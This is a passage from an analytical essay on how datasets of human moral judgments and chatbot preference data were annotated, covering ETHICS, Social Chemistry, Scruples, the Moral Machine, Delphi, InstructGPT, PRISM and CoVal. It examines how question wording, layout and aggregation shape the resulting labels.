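Part of the gap could come from combining three answers. One reported feature is enough for a violation, so if someone wrongly reports each absent feature 5% of the time, the chance of a false violation when all three are absent is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Combining answers can't easily explain why people who judged violations also reported individual features less often. They may have denied the features to justify a verdict they had already given, but when the researchers asked some people about the features first, their verdicts did not change significantly.

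Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone. This amounts to a higher standard of proof. Suppose someone thinks a dog is large with probability *p* and weighs the two possible mistakes. They should call it a violation only if

*p* > cost of a false accusation / (cost of a false accusation + cost of a missed violation)

The threshold is 0.5 if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 0.75 if a false accusation is three times as bad as a missed violation. A person who is 60% sure that the dog is large could then reasonably report that it is large but deny that it violates the code.

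Leniency is slightly different, because a lenient person may be certain that the dog is large but not want to get its owner into trouble. The gaps were larger for meals and dogs than for clothes and comments, which have a wearer or an author to blame. This is evidence against both explanations, since under either one might expect the largest gaps where there is someone to blame. It is only weak evidence, because a dog's owner can suffer too, and "large" or "high sugar content" may have been harder to judge than "obscene language".

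People may also have interpreted the features differently depending on the task. Someone describing a photograph could take "large" to mean large for a dog, while someone applying a pet code could take it to mean too large for an apartment. This would directly explain why people applying the code reported fewer features. The added context is evidence against this explanation, but not decisive evidence, because it described the setting without saying that the features were grounds for a ban.

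A rule's purpose may also matter, as it did for the woman who sang almost inaudibly after midnight. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found that both the text and the purpose of a rule affected language models' judgments of violations, and that these judgments tracked people's. Someone might therefore decide that a large but quiet dog does no harm in an apartment, but they could still report that the dog is large. Purpose alone therefore doesn't explain the lower rates of reported features.

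Researchers could separate some of these explanations by varying the penalty for a violation. If people are being lenient or demanding more proof, a heavier penalty should widen the gap. If they only read "large" differently in a pet code, their answers should be similar whether the penalty is a fine or eviction.

### What the trained models learned

Balagopalan and colleagues also trained image and text models on both kinds of labels, then compared their predictions with people's direct judgments of violations. Models trained on feature reports were less accurate and flagged too many violations. The average loss of accuracy was as large as that from corrupting 20–40% of the training labels or removing 50–95% of the training data.

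"Accurate" here means matching the direct judgments, which put these models at a disadvantage. Balagopalan and colleagues argue that the comparison is fair because such systems are supposed to reproduce the judgments people would make. That argument is good if the model replaces a human moderator, but less convincing if whoever wrote the rule wants it enforced literally, because then the people who gave the benefit of the doubt may have been the ones making mistakes.

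### Two meanings of "descriptive"

Röttger and colleagues call a label descriptive when it records the annotator's own view, whereas Balagopalan and colleagues use the word for labels that report factual features. Readers can therefore misunderstand the term "descriptive labels" in a dataset's description if it doesn't include the question annotators answered.

| Question about the nurse | What the label records | Term in Röttger and colleagues | Term in Balagopalan and colleagues |
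|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel that the lie was wrong?" | The annotator's own view | Descriptive | – |
| "Did she say something she knew to be false?" | A factual feature | – | Descriptive |
| "Did she violate the honesty policy?" | The application of a rule | Prescriptive | Normative |

Balagopalan and colleagues would qualify the table's last row. They classify both of Röttger's kinds of annotation as descriptive, because even the annotators with detailed guidelines said whether a post met the criteria for hate speech, not whether it violated a policy. The two questions are nearly the same, since a post that meets a company's criteria for hate speech will normally violate its policy against hate speech. But people might still be more reluctant to say "violation" than "meets the criteria", and neither experiment compared the two questions.

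### Layout, order and examples

Labels can change even if the definitions stay the same. *Annotation Sensitivity* randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a task, all with the same definitions and examples. The participants labeled 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, and a tweet could contain both.

| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
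| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

People used each label least often when both appeared on one screen, perhaps because ticking one box felt like enough. In the last two layouts, each label was more common when it came first. The researchers suggest that people may have been tired by the second round.

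Like order effects, layout effects can differ in direction between experiments. In an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues, annotators called 40% of tweets offensive when both labels were on one screen and 34–35% when the labels were on separate screens. In the larger experiment, annotators who saw both labels on one screen called the fewest tweets offensive.

The layout also affected models trained on the labels. Those trained on labels from the single screen were the worst at predicting offensive language. But models were no better at predicting labels from the layout they were trained on than labels from other layouts, so they don't seem to have learned a distinct standard from each layout.

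Language models, which developers increasingly use as annotators, are also sensitive to layout. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) gave the same 3,000 tweets to seven models in 12 task designs. The designs varied whether the model gave both labels together, whether it saw tweets singly or in groups of six, and whether it had to state its confidence. The median kappa was 0.91 when the same model repeated a design, and 0.76 between designs. Depending on the model and the design, the models labeled between 14.5% and 53.0% of the tweets as hate speech.

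A model can therefore repeat its labels almost perfectly under one design and still give different labels under another that is equally reasonable. Testing a layout on people doesn't solve the problem, because the same layout can affect people and models differently. Asking for both labels together lowered people's use of "offensive" by 6 percentage points but raised the models' use of it by 2.7.

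The effort of correcting a model's labels may also affect whether people change them. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that annotators changed fewer AI suggestions when they had to supply the correct value themselves. An unchanged label therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the annotator agreed with it.

Smaller changes to a question may matter as well. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports a small survey on how framing affects preference scores, with an average effect of 0.64 standard deviations. But this average ignores the direction of each effect, so chance differences, which can be sizeable in a small survey, don't cancel out. The average would therefore be above zero even if framing made no difference.

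Examples in instructions can also influence annotators. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 datasets for which crowdworkers had written questions or similar items. On average, 73% of the examples in the instructions shared one word pattern, such as "How long…", and about 60% of the workers' items had the same pattern. When the researchers repeated the task without examples for two of the datasets, the pattern became much less common.

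This is good evidence that writers copy examples, but the study did not test people who judge finished cases, and examples might affect their judgments differently. If every example of a wrongful lie involved money, annotators could decide that the nurse's lie was not wrongful, or they could ignore the examples and rely on their own view of lying.

### A conversation before labeling

What annotators do before they start can also change the views they report. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) asked 104 people to rate social media posts about immigration, religion or gender for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. Some first talked to a chatbot about their own experience of the topic and received a short first-person account based on the conversation. Both groups used the same rating scale and were invited to give their personal views.

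The people who had the conversation gave an average harm rating of 3.12 and called 17.3% of posts "clearly harmful", compared with 2.78 and 9.5% for those who didn't. They also agreed less with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07 compared with 0.11. Both alphas are low partly because the researchers wrote posts that people with different backgrounds would read differently.

The conversation may have reminded people of relevant experiences, or suggested that the researchers hoped they would notice harm. Munir and colleagues think the lower agreement counts against the second explanation, because they would expect a shared cue to bring answers closer together. But agreement could also fall if some people followed the cue and others ignored it. The written explanations give their view some support, since people who had the conversation referred more to their own knowledge and less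 to the literal text. However, the conversation had asked them about exactly that, so they may have assumed the researchers wanted such explanations.

The result complicates descriptive annotation because both groups gave their own views. Someone who has just talked about a parent's death may judge the nurse's lie differently than they otherwise would, and it is not obvious which answer a survey of moral views should record.

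### Recording the guideline behind each label

Annotators who receive detailed guidelines might not use them. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues, 2024) proposes guideline-centred annotation, in which annotators choose the guidelines that apply to an item and never see the final categories. A program then converts their choices into labels. In the nurse example, an annotator might choose "tells a patient something known to be false", and the program would record "violation".

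To compare the method with ordinary annotation, the researchers had two pairs of annotators classify 200 sentences from news articles as subjective or objective using 12 guidelines. The pair doing ordinary annotation chose a category directly. They reported that they relied increasingly on their own criteria and consulted the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences. They may have learned the guidelines well enough not to need them, but we can't tell from their labels.

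The other pair chose guidelines, and their choices led to the same category for 151 of the 200 sentences. In 66 of those 151 cases, the two annotators had not chosen the same guidelines. A dataset that stored only the categories would have recorded these 66 cases as full agreement. In a moral dataset, two annotators might both say that the nurse violated a policy, one because she lied and the other because she raised false hope, and then disagree about a nurse who raises false hope without lying.

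The extra information takes time to collect. The guideline pair needed about 150 minutes per batch of 100 sentences, and the ordinary pair needed about 60. Agreement on the final categories was slightly lower for the guideline pair, but with only one pair per method, this is weak evidence about the methods.

Hiding the categories stops annotators from choosing a verdict first and then finding a guideline to fit it. But a program then works out the verdict from what they report, and Balagopalan and colleagues found that this procedure produces too many violations. If their result applies here, guideline-centred annotation could label the nurse guilty more often than people would. To check, a project could ask a separate group whether she violated the policy and compare their answers with the program's verdicts.

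## What datasets of moral judgments asked their annotators

A developer who downloads a dataset of "human moral judgments" gets labels such as "wrong" or "it's bad", often without the questions annotators answered. Those questions are usually in the accompanying papers and appendices. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) collected rules of thumb about everyday behavior, such as "It's rude to run the blender at 5am." *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a benchmark of over 130,000 examples. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) gathered verdicts on personal stories from Reddit. The Moral Machine (Awad and colleagues, *Nature*, 2018) was a website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car should kill.

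Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) merged several earlier datasets into the Commonsense Norm Bank and trained a system called Delphi on it (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*). More recently, Park, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked annotators about actions in pictures (*MM-SCALE*), and Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) had annotators rate moral and other standards separately (*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*).

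| Dataset | Task or question | Who answered | Whose standard | How answers were combined | Described as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 | Which option matches the rule's "original judgment"? "What portion of people probably agree"? | 137 crowdworkers, nearly all long-term US residents | The rule's; people in general | Usually one worker per rule | "Everyday social norms and moral judgments" |
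| ETHICS, short everyday cases | Write one "clearly wrong" act and one that isn't; others relabel them | Crowdworkers in the US, Canada and UK | Commonsense morality | Kept if 4 of 5 agreed | "Basic human ethical judgements" |
| ETHICS, long everyday cases | Was the poster in the wrong? | Reddit users | Their own | Kept with 100 votes and 95% agreement | The same |
| Scruples, stories | Who is in the wrong? | Reddit users | Their own | Counts for each answer | "Community ethical judgments" |
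| Scruples, pairs | Which action is less ethical? | Five crowdworkers per pair | Their own | Counts for each answer | "Normative judgments" |
| Moral Machine | What should the self-driving car do? | Website visitors worldwide | Their own | Average effect of each characteristic | Moral preferences |
| Norm Bank | The questions of five earlier datasets | Those datasets' annotators | Mixed | Templates gave the answers a common format | A "moral textbook" |
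| MM-SCALE | "How morally acceptable is this action in this context?" | Three US or UK raters per case | Their own | Mean | Judgments of these annotators |
| Liga and colleagues | Which version is better, and by which standards? | Five fluent English speakers | Their own | Kept if 4 of 5 agreed | Moral, other normative or descriptive pairs |

### Rules for a five-year-old

Workers on Social Chemistry first read a one-line situation and wrote rules of thumb inspired by it. The guidelines told them to describe cultural expectations as if explaining them to a five-year-old who doesn't yet know how the world works. A worker who thought a custom was silly could therefore still write it down as a rule.

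Workers then answered questions about each rule. One question had options from "very bad" to "very good", and Forbes and colleagues told workers to record the rule's judgment rather than their own. If the rule were "It's kind to tell a dying patient a comforting lie," the schoolteacher, who thinks such lies are wrong, would have to answer "good".

The schoolteacher could express disagreement only by estimating how many people would agree, with options ranging from under 1% to over 90%. Forbes and colleagues wanted this question to show how common a belief is and to let workers mark their disagreement. These purposes conflict for her because she rejects the rule but expects most people to accept it. If she follows the wording and ticks "75–90%", the dataset doesn't record her own view. The question also doesn't specify which people she should think of.

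The estimates depended partly on who made them. Fifty workers each labeled the same 400 rules, and women and people in urban areas tended to expect more agreement, perhaps because they know different people or project their own opinions onto others. The public dataset doesn't include information about individual annotators, so *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) got it from the dataset's creators.

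Later researchers have treated the estimates as personal opinions. Lowmanstone, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Imputation to Individualize Predictions*, tried to predict how each annotator would have labeled items they never saw, so that a dataset would include everyone's view. Two of their six datasets consisted of these Social Chemistry estimates, with labels from "no one believes" to "universally true". A perfect prediction for the schoolteacher would give her guess about what other people believe, not what she thinks of the lie herself. It still makes sense to predict such guesses, because they differ between individuals.

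### Cases chosen for agreement

For the short everyday cases in ETHICS, workers had to write one scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator doesn't. This assignment determined each scenario's first label. Five other workers then relabeled each scenario, and Hendrycks and colleagues kept it if at least four agreed. They also avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment, because they did not want to test models on ambiguous dilemmas. This procedure is meant to exclude cases like the nurse's lie.

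ETHICS selected its cases for agreement, which is a reasonable way to test whether a model recognises obvious wrongs. The high agreement in the dataset is therefore not evidence that people mostly agree about morality.

The filter can also let some divisive cases through. If half of all potential annotators would call an act wrong, the chance that at least four out of five give the same answer is

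2 × (5 + 1) / 32 = 37.5%

| Share of people who would call the act wrong | Chance that at least 4 of 5 agree |
|---|---|
| 50% | 38% |
| 70% | 56% |
| 90% | 92% |

These figures assume that annotators answer independently. Few divisive cases may have reached this stage, because the writers were aiming for clear ones, but any that passed would have a label that looks like a consensus. The filter for the long Reddit cases was much stricter. It required at least 100 votes and 95% agreement, so if the votes were independent, a story that divided voters evenly would almost never pass. Hendrycks and colleagues kept about 1,000 contentious stories separately to test whether models can detect disagreement.

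They also had ten workers in India relabel each short test case, and the majority label matched the original 93.9% of the time. They suspect many mismatches came from idioms and misunderstandings rather than moral differences. The figure doesn't measure how much Indians and Americans agree in general, because the test included only cases on which English speakers in the other three countries had already agreed.

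Other parts of ETHICS did not ask for a verdict on an act. In the part on utilitarianism, workers ranked situations by how pleasant they would be from the perspective of "a typical person from the US", which is a prediction about someone else's feelings. In the part on justice, a justification counted as "reasonable" if annotators could easily imagine an everyday reasonable person giving it, so they could call it reasonable without accepting it themselves. In the part on virtue, they judged whether a character showed a trait such as honesty. Averaging a model's scores on all the parts therefore combines its success at different tasks.

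### One side of the story

The stories in Scruples come from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers can blame the author, the other person, everyone or nobody, or ask for more information. Lourie and colleagues collected 626,714 judgments on 32,766 stories. In the sample for which they report percentages, 54.4% of judgments blamed the other person and 29.8% blamed the author.

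Readers chose which stories to judge and heard only the author's side. Authors can leave out whatever makes them look bad, which may explain part of the imbalance. Or perhaps people who worry about their conduct enough to ask strangers are more often in the right. Both explanations are consistent with the votes.

Blaming one person also doesn't mean approving of what the other did. In one story, the author says "Sorry, not interested" and shuts the door before a salesman can speak. All seven counted judgments put the salesman in the wrong. Some of those readers may still have thought the author was a little rude and the salesman worse, but they could record that on the form only by blaming everyone.

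Lourie and colleagues recommend predicting the distribution of answers instead of a single correct one. This preserves disagreement, but the distributions are often imprecise because half of the stories have eight judgments or fewer. If five out of eight readers blame the author, the true share on the forum could be anywhere from about 25% to 91%, even if the eight were a random sample. The readers also may not have judged independently, since they could read others' comments before writing their own.

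Researchers have also used the forum's opinions differently. Lourie and colleagues counted people who commented directly on the story. Hendrycks and colleagues added up the upvotes on comments that expressed each verdict, although a reader might upvote a comment because it is funny. Forbes and colleagues ignored the verdicts and used the titles of posts as prompts for rules of thumb. The same story can appear in all three datasets with labels that mean different things.

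For the second part of Scruples, crowdworkers saw two actions taken from unrelated stories and chose the less ethical one. In one pair, all five workers picked telling a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library as the less ethical action, over putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. Workers had to pick one even if they saw nothing wrong with either, and Lourie and colleagues note that often neither action is clearly worse. The researchers also vetted workers with software that estimates reliability from agreement with other workers, so a careful worker who disagrees with the others can be rated unreliable.

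### Choosing whom the car kills

In each scenario, visitors to the Moral Machine website saw two possible outcomes of an unavoidable car crash and chose one. The potential victims differed in characteristics such as age, sex, fitness and social status. Awad and colleagues used about 40 million decisions to estimate how much each characteristic affected whom visitors spared. Visitors could not answer that the car should ignore a characteristic.

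Bigman and Gray objected in *Nature* in 2020 that the Moral Machine's forced choices made people seem more willing to discriminate than they are. When they added an option to treat the potential victims equally, most people chose it. Awad and colleagues published a reply defending their method.

A forced choice can detect indifference to age if people who don't care about age choose without regard to it, so that their choices cancel out over many scenarios. But people who want the car to ignore age may still use it as a tiebreaker when they have to choose. Suppose 80 out of 100 people want the car to ignore age and 20 want it to favor children. If the 80 choose at random, 60% of all choices will spare the child. If three-quarters of the 80 choose the child, the figure will be 80%. A regulator who saw only that figure might wrongly conclude that most people want cars to favor children.

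The answers to the equal-treatment question aren't necessarily more sincere. "Treat everyone equally" is a respectable thing to say, so some people may choose it to look good. The option is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the car should choose at random or always stay in lane. One question is better understood as measuring whom people would spare if someone must choose, and the other as measuring whether they want the choice to depend on personal characteristics.

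### Delphi as description and as verdict

Delphi responds to short descriptions of actions. It answers "It's wrong" to "killing a bear" and "It's OK" to "killing a bear to save a child". Its 1.7 million training examples came from five datasets: ETHICS, Social Chemistry, the pairs of actions from Scruples, a collection of stories about moral and immoral acts, and a set of social media posts labeled for offensiveness. According to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), ETHICS contributed only some of its short everyday cases.

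Jiang and colleagues call Delphi a descriptive model, meaning that it predicts people's moral judgments. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, answer that it can't avoid prescribing. Their main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A moral judgment says how people ought to act or how things ought to be.
2. Delphi gives a moral judgment about whatever a user describes.
3. So Delphi's answers are prescriptions, even if its developers only meant to describe opinion.

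The conclusion doesn't follow if an answer is clearly a report. A pollster who says "Most people here think this is wrong" isn't condemning anything. But Delphi's answer is "It's wrong", with no mention of whose opinion it predicts, so a user can easily mistake it for a moral judgment. Calling the training data a "moral textbook" encourages that reading, because students expect a textbook to be right. Developers could address this objection by having the system answer "Most of our US annotators would probably call this wrong."

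Talat and colleagues also object to using the majority's answer as guidance. They recall a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was very close. Weighing the ox could confirm that guess, but no measurement can confirm that a majority's moral judgment is right. They give the example of hostility to Roma people, a majority view in some parts of Europe. Disagreement also creates a conflict between Delphi's two possible roles, describing moral opinions and giving guidance. A good description would preserve conflicting opinions, but a system that gives one verdict has to choose between them.

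Jiang and colleagues draw a partial answer from the philosopher John Rawls. They say Rawls held that ethics must sometimes adjust theory to fit common moral opinion and sometimes reject common opinion as unjust. They present Delphi as a first step that supplies common opinion. This is a good reason to collect such data, but by the same account the opinions still need correcting, and Delphi's users see them uncorrected.

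Some of the judgments aren't about morality. Delphi labels it "bad" to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy, but Talat and colleagues regard this as a matter of health. They also point out that "Should I do my homework?" can be about what I want, what would serve my goals or what the rules require. Social Chemistry's workers had sorted its rules into morality, social norms, advice and statements of how things are. Forbes and colleagues used all the rules in their experiments but suggested that later researchers might filter them by category.

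The claim that Delphi describes people's judgments is also open to question. Talat and colleagues grant that a good model's answers might roughly match a poll of the population behind the data. But a poll that used Social Chemistry's instructions would ask people to transcribe the judgment in somebody else's rule, so even accurate predictions of their answers would not show what the workers themselves thought.

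*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, a later version of the Delphi paper published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, describes Delphi as trained to predict the moral judgments of US participants. This is more accurate about whose answers Delphi learned from, but it still calls all of them moral judgments. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) also describes the Norm Bank as a corpus of human moral judgments and uses it alongside ETHICS.

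### Newer questions

Park and colleagues took settings from the Norm Bank but collected new judgments. Raters saw a computer-generated image with several possible actions, rated how morally acceptable each action was from 1 to 5, and said whether their judgment depended on the text, the image or both. In one example, someone accepts an opened bottle of water from an older stranger. The text alone makes this sound risky, but the image shows a concerned passer-by helping an overheated person in public, and raters judged the act neutral. The question about text and image records part of the basis for a judgment, which most of the older datasets leave out.

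The dataset's 21,977 scores are averages, usually of three ratings. Ratings of 1, 3 and 5 give the same score as three ratings of 3, although the first set shows strong disagreement. Park and colleagues kept the cases on which raters disagreed, whereas ETHICS left such cases out. They state that agreement with these scores means agreement with their US and UK annotators, not universal moral correctness.

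The interface may have influenced the ratings, however. If a rating differed from a language model's prediction by at least one point, the rater had to reconfirm it. Otherwise, the interface invited the rater to suggest another action for the image. The model could not change a rating, but only raters who disagreed with it had to reconsider, which could have moved ratings towards its predictions. Some raters may have preferred reconfirming to suggesting another action, which would have moved ratings away from the predictions. Comparing the first ratings with the final ones would show whether either happened.

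Liga and colleagues wanted to know whether language models process moral judgments differently from other evaluations, so they needed examples that people regard as moral and examples that people don't. They wrote pairs of phrases that differ by a few words, such as "comforting" and "mocking" a crying child, or "greeting" and "avoiding" the host of a party. Five annotators, who did not know the intended categories, answered these questions about 242 pairs:

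- Which version is better, and how much worse is the other?
- Is anyone's action, choice or work being judged?
- If so, how far is the difference a matter of each of five standards, from 0 to 3?

The standards were moral (effects on other people), prudential (the person's own interests), etiquette, aesthetic, and epistemic (the quality of reasoning or evidence). Annotators could rate several of them highly. This avoids the problem with Delphi's soy milk example, which would score high on the prudential standard and low on the moral one.

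Annotators agreed almost perfectly about which version was better (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.977), but less about the kind of standard involved (0.738). Asking only which version was better would not have revealed that annotators sometimes disagreed about whether the matter was a moral one.

The ratings also depend on the definition of "moral". If morality concerns only effects on other people, someone who condemns Julie and Mark but accepts that nobody was harmed could not easily call their objection moral. They might choose etiquette, or rate every standard 0.

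The researchers dropped the 15 pairs in which a second standard seemed as relevant as the intended one and kept the other 227. The remaining moral pairs had an average moral rating of 2.8 and at most 0.2 on any other standard. Such clear examples suit an experiment that has to separate moral judgments from other kinds, but many real cases involve more than one standard. An annotator might think that the nurse's lie wronged her patient and was also unwise, because she could lose her job. A dataset meant to cover such cases would have to keep them and store both ratings.

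## What preference data for chatbots asked its annotators

Most datasets of moral judgments at least asked about right and wrong, but developers who collect preference data usually ask which of several chatbot replies is better. Most of the requests the chatbot is replying to have nothing to do with morality. Of the requests used to train the reward model for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system, about 1% asked for a moral judgment. What a chatbot says about the nurse may therefore depend partly on what annotators meant by "better" when they compared summaries and stories.

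*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) treats annotators' judgments as survey measurements rather than observations of stable preferences. If that is right, the survey's wording matters here too.

### Stated priorities or the annotator's own intuitions

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI collected the data for InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine replies to each request. The published instructions were to judge whether replies were helpful, truthful and harmless, and usually to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Outside high-stakes tasks such as medical advice, however, a much more helpful reply could rank higher if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless.

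Those instructions were for the final evaluation. For the training data, OpenAI had told the contractors to put helpfulness above the other two. Suppose the nurse asks a chatbot for a comforting lie to tell her patient. One reply supplies a convincing lie, and the other suggests comforting things that are true. Contractors could rank the lie first in the training data and second in the evaluation without changing their own views.

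For borderline cases, the evaluation instructions suggested a different question: "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant"? Someone in the nurse's position might prefer to receive the lie and still think the assistant shouldn't have written it.

OpenAI chose its contractors partly by how often they agreed with its researchers, aiming for at least 75% agreement on comparisons and on flagging sensitive text. The chosen contractors later agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second, unscreened group reached 77.3%, so the screening probably doesn't explain the agreement. The researchers also stopped asking whether a reply was "potentially harmful", because answering required too much speculation about how people would use the reply. They asked about narrower features instead, such as whether the reply denigrated a protected group.

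*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic kept the question broad, largely letting crowdworkers define "helpful" and "harmful" by their own intuitions. In one task, workers talked to a model and repeatedly chose the more helpful and honest of two replies, having been told that "lying isn't helpful". In the other, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the *more harmful* of the two, and the other reply was then treated as the better one in training. Nearly half of the comparisons in the core dataset came from this second task, so they record judgments about harm by workers who were trying to get the worse reply.

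The researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time. If either reply was equally likely to be chosen, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa about 0.26. The workers may have been careless or had different ideas of harm. Roughly 20 workers accounted for about 80% of the data when the researchers reviewed their work. Workers could say how strongly they preferred a reply, but the researchers discarded the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight, so a mild liking counted as much as a strong moral objection.

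*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' judgment to new cases, provide evidence about some fact or about what a community thinks, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. Coyne puts InstructGPT in the first category because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Coyne puts Anthropic's data in the second.

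The second classification does not settle what the answers are evidence of. Twenty prolific crowdworkers are a poor sample of public opinion, and Anthropic chose them for the quality of their conversations, not for expertise about harm. Coyne also warns that annotators told only to reward "harmless" replies may apply different standards, such as company policy, community standards or their own views. Coyne's example is InstructGPT, but the warning fits Anthropic's data better, because OpenAI at least defined its terms.

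### A slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect"

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) deliberately gave their 1,500 participants from 75 countries no guidelines, because they wanted to know how people differ. Participants first rated, in a survey, how important it was for a chatbot to be factual, creative and so on. The researchers then asked them to hold six conversations with chatbots: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models replied to each opening message, and participants rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

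The slider doesn't specify what makes a reply terrible. The schoolteacher could score the reply defending the nurse high for its gentle prose or low for its conclusion. Kirk and colleagues asked participants afterwards how much each feature had mattered to their choice. Their answers correlated only weakly with what they had called important in the survey.

The relationship may be weak for reasons other than people not knowing what they want. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the design of the task may have weakened it. Nearly everyone also rated factuality, fluency and helpfulness as very important (averages of 86 to 89 out of 100), which leaves little variation from which to measure a correlation. Someone who cares a great deal about facts can't choose on that basis if all four replies are equally factual. The scores are also noisy, as Ghafouri and colleagues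 found when they compared each person's ratings of similar requests.

### Comparing people's rankings with a written specification

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), researchers set out to compare public opinion with the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. They recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. Participants did not read the Spec. Each reviewed 5 to 20 invented requests on subjects where people might reasonably want different things from a chatbot. For each request, they ranked four replies by their own preference and explained the ranking. Three replies represented different opinions about the best answer, and the fourth came from GPT-4o.

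The researchers then gave the same replies to a reasoning model, the Model Spec Ranker, and told it to rank them according to the Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure measures how often people agreed with one model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec leaves a lot open and that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its reading. The model may therefore have ranked some replies higher because people tend to like them, regardless of the Spec. To check, researchers could have the same model rank the replies without the Spec. If its rankings still matched people's 80% of the time, the original figure would be weak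 evidence that people agree with the Spec.

Where participants and the ranker disagreed, the researchers looked for changes to the Spec that would reduce the disagreement. In one procedure, a reasoning model proposed changes and kept those that made the ranker's answers more like the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model judged whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed, for instance, that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated procedure had missed this. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest.

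### From "I prefer this reply" to "models should do this"

A new default for a chatbot affects everyone who doesn't change the settings. To get there from a ranking, one needs an argument something like this:

1. Most participants preferred reply A to reply B.
2. They preferred it because it had a certain feature, such as taking a clear position.
3. They would also want replies with this feature to go to other people who make similar requests.
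4. They would still want this after considering its effects across millions of conversations.
5. So chatbots should take a clear position by default.

The rankings establish only the first step. Participants' explanations help with the second, though people may misreport their reasons. The third and fourth steps need answers to other questions. The schoolteacher shows how those answers might come apart:

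| Question about the replies | What the schoolteacher might say |
|---|---|
| Which do you prefer? | The one that defends the nurse, because it is gentler |
| Which agrees with you? | The one that says the lie was wrong |
| Which should chatbots give by default? | Neither; they should set out both views |
| May they give the others on request? | Yes |

If OpenAI changed the default to match her ranking, chatbots would defend the nurse to everyone, which she doesn't believe and didn't ask for.

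OpenAI acknowledges that the study was designed to reveal individual preferences on specific requests, and that participants did not have to consider wider effects such as mass political persuasion. Participants also judged behavior without weighing competing principles, so someone could rank an erotic reply first without thinking about children who might use the same chatbot. Internal reviewers considered such matters instead. This is a sensible precaution, but the new defaults therefore combine the public's preferences with the company's judgment about their consequences. The researchers also did not ask participants whether they agreed with the final proposals.

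Asking annotators a different question would shorten the argument. Coyne's example is whether "the system should not be able to produce this output". This is a question about policy, so it at least prompts annotators to think about other users, though they would still need to know something about those users. Coyne also thinks annotators need to be representatives of the world's population before they can claim any authority over a system, and the new wording would not make a thousand volunteers who read English into such representatives.

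### What the criteria reveal

In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), participants ranked the replies, then rated six criteria that a reply might meet, each from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria.

The criteria show disagreements that a ranking can hide. In one request, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. One criterion called for "a clear moral objection" and another for a neutral tone that neither scolds nor applauds, and both had positive average ratings. Two people could rank the same refusal first, one because it objects to discrimination and the other because it does so calmly.

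Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version of the dataset, which keeps up to four highly rated and compatible criteria per request. For the manager's request, the criteria require the chatbot to warn about legal penalties, challenge stereotypes, point out the business advantages of women in leadership and not encourage advertising for men only. This version leaves out both the moral objection and the neutral tone, so it reasonably summarizes what participants had in common but doesn't show that they disagreed about whether to condemn the manager.

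Average ratings can hide disagreement in the full version too, as they do in MM-SCALE. The scoring rule also has an odd consequence. Each criterion that a reply meets adds

mean rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

to its score, before an adjustment for the highest possible total. A criterion that 16 people rate +4 on average adds 4 × 2 = 8. A criterion that one participant writes and rates +8 also adds 8, because nobody else saw it. The rule therefore lets a single person's strong wish count as much as the moderate wishes of 16 people.

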